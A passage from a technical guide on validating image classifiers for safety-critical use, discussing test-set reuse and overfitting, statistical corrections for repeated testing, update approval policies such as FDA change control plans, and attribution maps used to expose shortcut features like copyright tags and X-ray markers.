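Developers can also fit a detector to the test set without training on it. Suppose a detector misses 80 of 1,000 test pedestrians, 30 of them in the same underpass. The developers film more people there, add the pictures to the training data and retrain. The new version finds all 30, so the measured miss rate drops from 8% to 5%. That is low enough to pass even with a confidence bound, but if other underpasses look different, the detector is hardly any better on the road.

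The HUDD experiments follow this pattern, since they took both the error clusters and the final scores from the same test set. In discussing threats to validity, Fahmy and colleagues cover the choice of networks, the realism of the simulators and the clustering algorithm, but not this reuse. They describe retesting on the same set as part of the normal process for improving a network.

Reuse of the test set probably explains only a small part of the reported gains. The two simpler methods in the comparison did not use the test errors, yet the better of the two still achieved at least two-thirds of HUDD's improvement for five of the six networks. HUDD's small lead over them remains in doubt. The rule should be stricter for an acceptance decision, with a test set counted as development data once developers have studied its errors.

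### What happened on public benchmarks

Researchers have tuned classifiers to the same public test images for years, so if reuse did as much harm as the worst case allows, results on those images should be badly inflated. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They drew the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

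Every classifier did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The newest classifiers tended to lose less than the older ones. If reuse of the old test set had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, since their developers had the longest time to tune them. Each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the images they had collected, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

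These results are reassuring for comparing two classifiers, but less so for applying an acceptance threshold. The best CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the old images to 95.5% on the new ones, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. If the maximum acceptable error rate had been 3%, the classifier would have passed on the old images and failed on the new ones, although the researchers had tried hard to make the two sets alike.

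A second study measured the effect of reuse more cleanly, using data from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, on which competitors see their scores throughout, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little sign of harm from reuse. Even among the top submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

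Later work mostly agrees. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reports that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance and large gaps in some competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) also concludes that reuse was not a problem in practice, but it relies on the same two studies.

Some competitors have nevertheless overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics competition on Kaggle with close to 2,000 participants. The team that led the public ranking had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, but finished eighth on the private data.

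A single safety test set warrants more care than this record suggests. An effect of one percentage point is minor on a benchmark where classifiers reach 75% accuracy, but it is a seventh of a 7% limit and ten times a limit of 0.1%. The safety team may also learn more from each test than Kaggle competitors, who get a single score and no labels. Engineers who inspect every missed pedestrian know exactly what to fix.

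The size and makeup of the test set matter too. Three of the 34 Kaggle competitions scored by plain accuracy showed large gaps between public and private scores. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. In another, the public part had only 90 examples. The third used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A pedestrian test set with 1,000 frames from 50 encounters, or with three human figures, looks more like these exceptions than like most of the competitions, which often had tens of thousands of test examples.

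### The price of another attempt

The simplest remedy is to use a new final test set for every attempt, because developers can't have fitted their detector to images they haven't seen. But a candidate can still pass by luck. If twenty candidates each have an 8% miss rate, and each passes if it misses no more than 70 of its own 1,000 images, the chance that at least one passes is again 94%. Similarity between the candidates no longer lowers this chance much, because each is tested on different images. The team would also have to collect and label 20,000 pedestrian images.

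The team has to set the number of attempts before making the first one. The Bonferroni correction, a standard statistical rule, then divides the permitted chance of a wrong pass by that number. If the team allows a 5% chance over four attempts, the limit for each attempt is 1.25%.

| Attempts allowed | Permitted chance of a wrong pass at each | Most misses allowed in 1,000 images | Chance that a detector with a true miss rate of 5% passes a given attempt |
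|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56 | 83% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 52 | 65% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 49 | 48% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 47 | 37% |

Each extra attempt makes all the others harder to pass. A team that expects to need four attempts could instead improve the detector using development data and run the final test once the detector clears the threshold there with some margin.

When the team reuses one test set, the correction has to cover every candidate the developers might have submitted, depending on earlier results. Suppose they learn only whether each candidate passed. The second candidate could then be either of two, depending on the first result, and the third could be any of four. Over twenty tests, this makes 1,048,575 possible candidates. If they learn the exact number of misses each time, there are far more.

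The next table gives the approximate number of test images needed to show, with 95% confidence over the whole series, that a detector's miss rate is below 7%. The figures are for a detector that misses 5% of the test images.

| What the developers do | Candidates to correct for | Pedestrian images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run a single test | 1 | 480 |
| Run twenty tests on candidates chosen in advance | 20 | 1,250 |
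| Run twenty tests, learning only "pass" or "fail" after each | 1,048,575 | 4,300 |
| Run twenty tests, learning the exact number of misses | up to (n + 1)¹⁹ for n images | 62,000 |

The last figure is for the worst case, in which a developer exploits every test result as cleverly as possible. Real developers don't do this, which helps explain why the benchmarks held up so well.

For a first acceptance decision, an outside tester can safely use the same 1,250 images up to twenty times if the tester holds the images, reports nothing except "fail" and stops at the first "pass". Developers then choose a new candidate only after an unbroken run of failures, so there is one possible candidate at each step and twenty in all, and the second row of the table applies. The drawback is that the developers don't learn why a candidate failed and have to find the cause in their own development data.

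### Reporting less about each test

Some methods give developers more than a pass or fail but less than the exact result. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes a method for competitions that updates a competitor's public score only when a submission clearly beats their previous best. This hides small improvements that may be due to luck, so competitors cannot build on them. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the method that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small, as it usually is in safety work.

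The reusable holdout, published the same year as the Ladder, adds random noise to each result before the developers see it. If exact reporting supports a given number of tests in the worst case, the reusable holdout supports the square of that number. But Feng, Pennello and colleagues point out in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) that the theoretical guarantees for such methods require very large test sets or a lot of noise.

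Their own method is meant for smaller test sets, particularly in medicine, and for products that developers keep updating after release. Four of the paper's six authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though it doesn't represent the agency's official views.

1. The developer and the tester agree on the number of tests and on the permitted chance of ever approving an unacceptable update. The experiments used 10%.
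2. They divide that 10% in advance among all the candidates that the developer might submit.
3. After each test, the developer learns only whether the update was approved.
4. When an update passes, its share of the 10% moves to later tests. In the experiments, 80% of the share went to the next test and 80% of the remainder to the one after that.
5. The tester relaxes the correction if the updates resemble each other, or if they resemble updates generated by a plan that the developer wrote down beforehand.

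The fourth step makes the method less strict than a plain Bonferroni correction. If an update passes a test run at the 1% level, the next test gains 0.8 percentage points, and if that next update fails, the following test gains 0.16 points. Passing the share on is safe because a correct approval uses up none of the permitted error. If the approval was wrong, the error the procedure was meant to prevent has already happened, and a second wrong approval doesn't count as a further failure.

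In the first experiment, a simulated developer deliberately tried to overfit to a test set of only 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates were worse. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A tester who checked each update separately at the 10% significance level approved at least one in 75% of the simulated runs. This tester concluded that AUC had improved by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by an average of 0.025. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of a wrong approval to 10%.

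In the second experiment, the developer retrained honestly on a growing stream of data and could test 15 updates on 800 cases. The plain Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, while the new methods approved 4.5 to 5.5. By the end, the average AUC was 0.75 with the plain correction and 0.80 with the best new method. A third experiment used intensive care records to predict dangerously low blood pressure, with 500 admissions as the test set. The methods ranked in the same order, but the differences were smaller.

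None of these experiments used images, and the first two used simple models on simulated data. The mathematics applies to any classifier, but the gain in approvals could be larger or smaller for an image network. The mathematics also covers only wrong approvals that result from chance and from reusing the test set. It does not correct for a test set with too few night images, which would leave the same gap in the testing of every update.

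### Small losses that add up

An update can be worthwhile even if it is slightly less accurate, for example because it runs faster or works with a cheaper camera. Approval rules therefore often permit a small loss of accuracy, called a non-inferiority margin. Suppose the rule allows each new version a miss rate up to one percentage point higher than the previous version's, and ten updates in a row each raise it by 0.8 points. Each update is within the margin, so the tester is right to approve it under the rule, but together they raise the miss rate by 8 points, for example from 5% to 13%.

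Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual loss of effectiveness that can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same process for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They compared several approval policies, all with a margin of 5 percentage points for sensitivity and specificity. An update had to be within the margin on both measures and better on at least one.

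In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures switching places at each update. In another, the updates improved at first, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

| Approval policy | Gradual decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
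|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| The same, but allow more approvals after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved version let sensitivity fall by more than 7 points after about nine approved updates. Comparing only with the original version prevented that, but did badly in the second simulation, where the original was weak. After a period of improvement, an update much worse than the current version could still beat the original. Comparing each update with every approved version worked in both simulations.

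This protection slightly slows good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% and 75.7% over the whole period under the two protective policies, compared with 77.1% when each update only had to match its predecessor. For one pair of policies, the gap between the final models is 4 points in the paper's text but almost zero in its results table.

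The protective policies also depend on a better model staying better. When the simulated conditions changed so that the old and new models alternately performed better, the first protective policy had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when no updates were made. A team whose data shift with the seasons should therefore test updates on data from a whole year.

For a pedestrian detector, the simplest safeguard is to apply the original acceptance threshold to every update, in addition to any comparison with earlier versions. In the example with ten updates, the miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.6% after two updates, and the third would fail at 7.4% if the test set were large enough to detect such a small excess over the threshold. Updates could still use up most of the original safety margin without failing, so the team should also limit the total increase in the miss rate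 relative to the best version so far.

### New errors in a better model

A retrained classifier can have a lower error rate and still get images wrong that the old version got right. Engineers call these new errors regressions. The agreement figures from Mania and colleagues give an idea of how common regressions can be. If two classifiers are both right or both wrong on 85% of images, only one of them is right on the other 15%. If the new classifier is two percentage points more accurate, it corrects the old one's errors on 8.5% of images and makes new errors on 6.5%.

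That estimate is probably too high for ordinary retraining, because the 66 classifiers included very different designs. But even a few regressions matter if they have a common cause. If a detector goes from 60 misses in 1,000 to 50, but 20 of the 50 are new and all 20 show people pushing prams, it has improved overall but also has a new hazard. Drivers who have learned when the old version fails will not expect the new one to miss people with prams.

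To catch regressions, testers can compare the old and new versions image by image, as in the retraining loop, and limit the new misses in each slice named in the hazard analysis. Showing with 95% confidence that an update newly misses fewer than 1% of the pedestrians in a slice takes 299 independent images with no new misses. Teams also often keep a set of images that every new version must classify correctly, such as those from past incidents. This set helps catch regressions, but once developers have trained on similar images, passing is only weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in other situations.

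Two versions can also have the same test score but behave differently in use. Suppose 10% of test pedestrians appear against a low sun. Version A misses 6% of pedestrians in every condition. Version B misses 42% of those against a low sun and 2% of the others, so it also misses 6% overall. In winter, when 30% of pedestrians appear against a low sun, version A still misses 6% but version B misses 14%.

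Such differences may not show up on a second test set of the same kind. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers with similar accuracy on the original test set usually lost similar amounts of accuracy on a new one. For instance, two ImageNet classifiers that scored 78.3% and 78.0% on the original set scored 67.0% and 66.1% on the new one. Testers therefore need to change the conditions, for example by collecting extra images with low sun or adding glare to existing ones. They also need to repeat these tests for every version, because a retrained network may not have kept the strengths of the previous one.

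### Agreeing on changes in advance

The FDA used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms, which do not change after approval, and required a separate review of later updates. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes and a procedure for checking them in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon wrote their paper on bio-creep because the proposal did not specify a design for that procedure.

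The proposal has since become the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and, if the FDA authorises it, can make the listed changes without a new marketing application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024). The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices on 4 December 2024. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025.

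According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes, sets out the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assesses their impact. Rules about retesting fit naturally with the methods. For example, a plan for a retinal classifier might allow the manufacturer to retrain it for two new cameras, with at most three attempts on a test set that an outside firm holds. Each new version would have to meet the original limits for sensitivity and specificity, stay within one percentage point of the best earlier version, and miss no more sight-threatening cases than that version did.

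Writing down the rules for comparing versions before retraining prevents a manufacturer from choosing the most favourable comparison afterwards. It also means the regulator must do much of its work at the start, because if the plan lets the manufacturer compare each version only with the last, the manufacturer can follow it exactly and still end up with a much worse classifier.

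## Checking with attribution maps where the classifier looks

All the tests described so far count right and wrong answers. But a classifier can get the right answer by using a spurious feature, and these tests won't detect this if the test images share that feature with the training images. Suppose a carmaker films most of its pedestrians at striped crossings, and the detector learns to rely partly on the stripes. It will do well on test images filmed at the same crossings, but miss many more pedestrians on roads without stripes.

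Testing by slice would expose the problem only if someone had thought to make "away from a crossing" a slice. An attribution map that highlights the stripes can suggest that slice. When a classifier gets the right answer by relying on a cue like the stripes, researchers call it the Clever Hans effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand questions but relied on cues in the questioner's face, and couldn't answer without seeing it.

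### How to compute a map

Each method starts from the classifier's score S for one class, such as "horse", and gives every pixel or region a number. The simplest is the input gradient:

∂S / ∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The gradient is quick to compute, but it measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel rather than how much the pixel contributed to the score. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues applied it to a network that plays the video game Breakout. The gradient was strongest around the ball instead of on it, because it marked the places where a ball would have changed the network's output most.

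Integrated gradients measure contribution by comparing the image with a reference image x′, which is often plain black:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The program fades from the reference image to the real one and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies each average by the pixel's change in brightness. The products for all pixels add up to the difference in the classifier's score between the two images.

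The choice of reference matters because a pixel with the same value in the input and the reference always gets zero attribution. With a black reference, a pedestrian's black coat would receive no attribution even if the detector depended on it. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reduced this problem with expected gradients, a method that averages over many reference images, in this case X-rays of people without COVID-19.

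Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, until it reaches the pixels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to it. If a neuron with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3 and 1, the two neurons below it get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so the two neurons would get 30 and −29 times the relevance of the neuron above. Practical versions of the rule prevent this. HUDD, the method for grouping errors, builds its heatmaps of inner layers in the same way.

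Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of many coarse grids. Each grid, Aᵏ, records where in the image the network has detected a particular pattern. Grad-CAM gives each grid a weight and adds them together:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Z is the number of cells in a grid, so the weight αₖ is how much the score changes, on average, when slightly more of pattern k is detected in a cell. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, leaving only evidence in favour of the class.

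The resulting attribution map is blurry. If a network reduces a 224 × 224 pixel image to a 7 × 7 grid, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and a distant pedestrian may fill less than one cell. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) show a map whose highlighted area covers almost an entire mole, and they call the explanation clinically meaningless.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, which makes it suitable for one bought from a supplier. A tester covers one region of the image, records how far the score drops, and repeats this for every region:

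S(x) − S(x with region i covered)

A 224 × 224 image takes 49 runs with non-overlapping patches of 32 × 32 pixels. But a covered patch looks unusual, so the score may change because of the patch rather than what it hides.

### A four-pixel example

Suppose an image consists of four pixels: a horse's head with a brightness of 1, its body at 0.5, a photographer's tag at 1 and some grass at 0.8. A classifier calculates its score for "horse" as follows:

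S = 2 × head × body + 3 × tag

The score is 4, of which the horse supplies 1 and the tag 3. The grass has no effect.

Integrated gradients with a black reference averages each part's gradient as the whole image brightens evenly from black, then multiplies that average by the part's change in brightness. At a fraction α of the way, the head has a brightness of α and the body 0.5α. The head's gradient is 2 × body, or α, which averages 0.5. Multiplying by the head's change in brightness, 1, gives an attribution of 0.5. The body's gradient is 2α, which averages 1, and multiplying by its change in brightness, 0.5, also gives 0.5. The tag's gradient is always 3, so its attribution is 3. The attributions add up to 4, the same as the score.

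| Pixel | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion with black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Body | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tag | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share on the horse | 50% | 25% | 40% |

All three methods give the tag the highest value, but the horse's share differs between them. Covering either the head or the body removes the horse's whole contribution, so occlusion counts it twice. A threshold for the horse's share is therefore valid only for the method it was set for.

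### Turning maps into a test

Anyone who looks at a few colourful maps can find one that seems convincing. A check that counts as evidence needs a fixed procedure:

1. Developers write down which part of the image the classifier should use, and people mark it on each image as an object mask. For a pedestrian detector this is the person, and for a pneumonia classifier it is the lungs.
2. Before computing any maps, the team chooses the method, the reference image, the measure and the pass mark.
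3. They draw a random sample of images from the development test data. They then add more correct and incorrect classifications from each slice named in the hazard analysis. Only the random sample shows how common a problem is.
4. They compute each map for the class at issue. For a missed pedestrian this is "pedestrian", even though the detector's answer was "no pedestrian".
5. They compare each map with the object mask. A false alarm has no object and so no mask, which means someone has to inspect its map by eye.
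6. They look at every image that fails, and edit out the suspected feature to see whether the score changes.

The sample should include correct classifications because the retraining loop leaves them out. If the classifier recognises a horse by a tag, the classification is still correct, so nobody would otherwise look at it.

The number of images needed depends on how common the spurious feature is. If it affects one image in five, a random sample of 14 has a 96% chance of containing at least one affected image. If it affects one in 100, the team needs 299 images for a 95% chance.

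A common measure is the share of positive attribution inside the mask, which is the sum of the positive values inside it divided by the sum of all positive values in the image. The simpler pointing game counts an image as a hit if its highest attribution value is inside the mask, and reports the percentage of hits. It uses only the location of that value, so it ignores faint noise elsewhere but also the rest of the map. In the four-pixel example, all three methods would record a miss.

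Both measures depend on the size of the mask. Suppose 65% of the attribution is inside it.

| Share of the image covered by the mask | Attribution inside | Compared with an even spread | Attribution per pixel, inside compared with outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 3.25 times | 7.4 times |
| 60% | 65% | 1.08 times | 1.2 times |

If attribution were spread evenly over the image, 20% of it would fall inside the smaller mask and 60% inside the larger one. Finding 65% of the attribution inside the mask is therefore a strong result for the smaller mask but means almost nothing for the larger one. Similarly, in the pointing game, a pixel picked at random would fall inside the larger mask 60% of the time.

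Lapuschkin and colleagues account for size by dividing the average relevance outside the object's rectangle by the average inside, counting only pixels with positive relevance. A lower ratio is better. If every pixel had positive relevance, the ratio would be 0.13 for the smaller mask and 0.81 for the larger one.

Even with this correction, a map that always highlighted the centre would score well, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. A stricter test also measures each map against the mask of a different image. If the classifier responds to the object, the share of the map's attribution inside its own image's mask should be clearly higher than the share inside the other mask.

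The pass mark should apply to individual images because an average can hide the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Suppose a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag. On those pictures 10% of the attribution falls on the horse, and on the others 80% does. The average is 66%, which would pass a mark of 65%. A better rule would require, for instance, that in at least 95% of the images in each slice, attribution per pixel be at least four times as high inside the mask as outside. The figures are a matter of judgement, and one way to choose them is to train a version of the classifier on images with a planted tag, then set a mark that this version fails.

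### Spurious features that maps have exposed

The photographer's tag comes from a real case. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers, a deep neural network and an older type called a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used as a benchmark for years. Over all 20 kinds of object, the network had a mean average precision of 72%, compared with 60% for the Fisher vector classifier. For horses the two scored almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

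Layer-wise relevance propagation maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner. The researchers confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag by editing pictures. When they erased the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's answer became "horse".

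The network had its own fault, which was to treat the filling at the edges of pictures as a sign of an aeroplane. The developers had added the filling to make oblong pictures square, as the network required, and in pictures of aeroplanes it was mostly plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not notice the fault when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. They discovered it only after a program grouped similar maps, and they confirmed it by filling in the edges differently, which strongly affected the network's output. The network's average outside-to-inside ratio did not stand out for aeroplanes, which is another reason not to rely on averages.

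A high ratio doesn't always indicate a fault as clear as the tag. The network also had high ratios for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which often appear together in photographs. Evidence outside the mask may be useful and harmless, so engineers have to judge whether it will still be there when the system is in use.

DeGrave and colleagues trained COVID-19 classifiers the same way as several recently published ones. These classifiers had a more serious fault, because it came from how researchers had assembled the data. The 408 X-rays of people with COVID-19 came from scientific articles and websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of people without it came from a single American hospital system. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly separated people with COVID-19 from those without it. The classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half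 of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. To test whether the side markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image and rose by 13.85 for the second. The second change multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a predicted probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few had as large an effect. The test used a single pair of images, so it shows that the markers can determine the classifier's answer, but not how often they do.

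Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds by a factor of about 700. Patients with the disease had tended to be positioned slightly differently from those without it, and the networks used this difference.

Testing at another hospital is the usual safeguard against such features, but DeGrave and colleagues found that it is not always enough. Some differences in patients' position were the same in both collections, so a network could use them and still do well on the outside data. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. When the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, their own department at the University of Washington made the stronger claim that the models had ignored clinically significant indicators (Allen School, 2021). That seems slightly overstated, since some of the maps highlighted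 the lungs.

The evidence is weaker in the skin-lesion study by Young and colleagues, who trained 30 networks to tell melanoma from harmless moles using 6,017 images. The networks' average AUC was 85%, comparable to published systems. The researchers made maps for some of the networks with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by testing many combinations of regions. One network with an AUC of 85% correctly identified a melanoma with 99.9% confidence. Another with the same AUC called the same lesion a harmless mole with 99.6% confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

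Young and colleagues did not edit the corners to see whether the answer changed, so the maps give good reason to suspect that the network relied on the corners but do not confirm it. Cropping or brightening the corners would have settled the question for that image. Young and colleagues also suggest using maps while a system is in service, so that a doctor could disregard an answer if the map highlights something irrelevant. But they warn that a map centred on the lesion does not show that the network used the lesion in a medically meaningful way.

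These studies are several years old, but reviewers still use cases like them to explain the danger. One of the first examples in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) is a pneumonia classifier from 2018 that relied on marks specific to each hospital. All these features are fairly easy to recognise once a map highlights them. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution maps helped real users find biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones.

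Some spurious features have no specific location in an image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers trained to detect one particular difference between X-rays, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate the COVID-19 images in a collection from the others, a network could use that difference as a shortcut. The researchers found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. Sharpness affects the lungs as much as the rest of the image, so a network that used it could still pass a comparison with lung masks.

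### Repairing the classifier

The most direct repair is to remove the spurious feature from the images. Developers can crop the corners of skin photographs or cover the letters on X-rays. They have to treat every image the same way, including those the system receives in use. If they covered the tag with a grey square only on pictures of horses, the classifier would learn to associate the grey square with horses instead. The blue edges in the aeroplane pictures were introduced in a similar way, by a step meant only to make the images square.

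For X-rays, a more thorough version is to keep only the lungs. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a system by Bassi and Attux in which one network outlines the lungs and another classifies what is inside. The system's maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of bias from the data set. For example, removing everything outside the lungs would still leave differences in contrast between hospitals.

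Developers can instead vary the feature so that it is no longer correlated with the label. Suppose a training set has 5,000 images, 500 of them of horses, and a tag appears on 100 of the horse images and none of the 4,500 other images. If the developers paste the same tag onto 900 of those other images, horses make up 100 of the 1,000 tagged images, or 10%. That is the same share as in the whole training set, so the tag no longer helps to predict the label.

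Developers need different data to deal with features like a patient's position, which nobody can paste into an image convincingly. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images to match the patients on whom the system will be used. The data must include both sick and healthy patients from each source. If all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, more images of the same kind won't help. Neither will the common algorithms that train a network to ignore an image's source, because the source perfectly predicts the diagnosis.

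Even training on sick and healthy patients from the same region may not be enough. When DeGrave and colleagues did this with patients from one region of Spain, performance still fell sharply on outside images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents software that checks large collections of X-rays and flags images for people to review, so that developers can find such differences before a network learns them.

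A third approach leaves the images alone and changes the training. The developers add a penalty for attribution outside the object mask:

total loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (∂S / ∂xᵢ)², summed over the pixels outside the mask

Training reduces the total loss, and λ sets how much weight the penalty has. In the four-pixel example, the tag has a gradient of 3, so with λ at 0.1 it adds 0.9 to the loss. If training reduced the tag's gradient to 1, it would add only 0.1. If λ is too high, it can also stop the network from using helpful surroundings, such as the road under a pedestrian.

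Fel tried a related method, training networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right label. The networks' strategies became more human-like, and their accuracy rose.

After this kind of training, however, a good map is weaker evidence, because the developers have trained the network to produce maps that stay inside the mask. It is like a good score on images the network has already seen. The penalty can also miss a tag that the network relies on. If the network's response to the tag has levelled off, a small change in brightness has no effect and the gradient is close to zero, although removing the tag completely would still change the answer.

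Developers should therefore judge a repair by editing images and counting errors again. The table gives invented miss rates for a horse classifier before and after a repair. A fifth of the horse pictures in the classifier's test set have a tag.

| Horse pictures | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|
| With a tag | 5% | 14% |
| Without a tag | 15% | 14% |
| Whole test set | 13% | 14% |
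| Tagged pictures with the tag erased | 45% | 14% |

The repair has worked, since erasing the tag no longer affects the classifier's output. However, the miss rate on the whole test set has risen by one percentage point because the classifier no longer uses the tag as an easy clue. A team that chose the version with the best score on the ordinary test would reject the repaired one.

### What safety arguments and regulators ask for

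Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, show where such a check could fit in a safety case. They draw on proposals by the FDA and an international forum of medical-device regulators to divide the validation of a medical model into three parts. Developers have to show that the model performs well, that its software works correctly and repeatably, and that its output is clinically meaningful. Explanation methods help mainly with the third part, for which developers need evidence that the model bases its output on factors really connected to the patient's condition.

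Their worked example is a network that uses 25 items of patient data, rather than images, to predict whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The network had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best simpler model, so they accepted that it would be harder to understand. They then ranked the items by influence on the prediction. Sedation level came first and oxygen concentration second, while age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Published evidence and the clinicians they consulted supported this ranking.

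In the safety argument, the claim that the model has learned a valid clinical association rests on two narrower claims, that the explanation method was a reasonable choice and that clinical evidence supports what it found. For an image classifier, the developers would similarly have to justify their choice of attribution map before presenting the comparison with the masks. An assessor could then reject the method without disputing the comparison's results.

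Jia and colleagues consider images particularly difficult because a highlighted region may not correspond to anything meaningful to a doctor. A bright patch over a lung does not show whether the network responded to the shape of a shadow or to its contrast. For images, they prefer methods that measure how much a concept defined in advance by clinicians influences the answer. They also state that developers should produce new explanations whenever they update the model. A map check on version one is therefore no evidence about version two, even if both have the same miss rate. They conclude that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient to assure safety, and that clinical trials will often also be necessary.

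General guidance leaves much of the detail to developers. Jia and colleagues say AMLAS sets good high-level objectives but doesn't give enough detail on how to meet them, and they present their own work as a complement to it. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass/fail criterion for every test case, so a carmaker that submitted an attribution check as a test would need to have written down its pass mark. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that developers and investigators need from those that pilots or controllers need while using a system. Comparing attribution maps with object masks helps developers and investigators. A heatmap would be of little help to a pilot approaching a No Entry sign, who has about three seconds to react.

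## How much an attribution check proves

Suppose a pedestrian detector passes the comparison with object masks because, in at least 95% of images, attribution per pixel is four times as high on the person as elsewhere. Four other things must be true before its developers can conclude that it recognises people by their appearance and will keep doing so on the road.

1. The map depends on what the network has learned as well as on the picture.
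2. The network responds to the right feature of the person, such as body shape, and not to something else in the same place.
3. People who look at the maps draw the right conclusions from them.
4. The test images contain the features that will matter in use.

### Whether the map depends on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and comparing each new map with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so its map should look quite different. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it matched those labels on more than 95% of its training images. It could only have memorised them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

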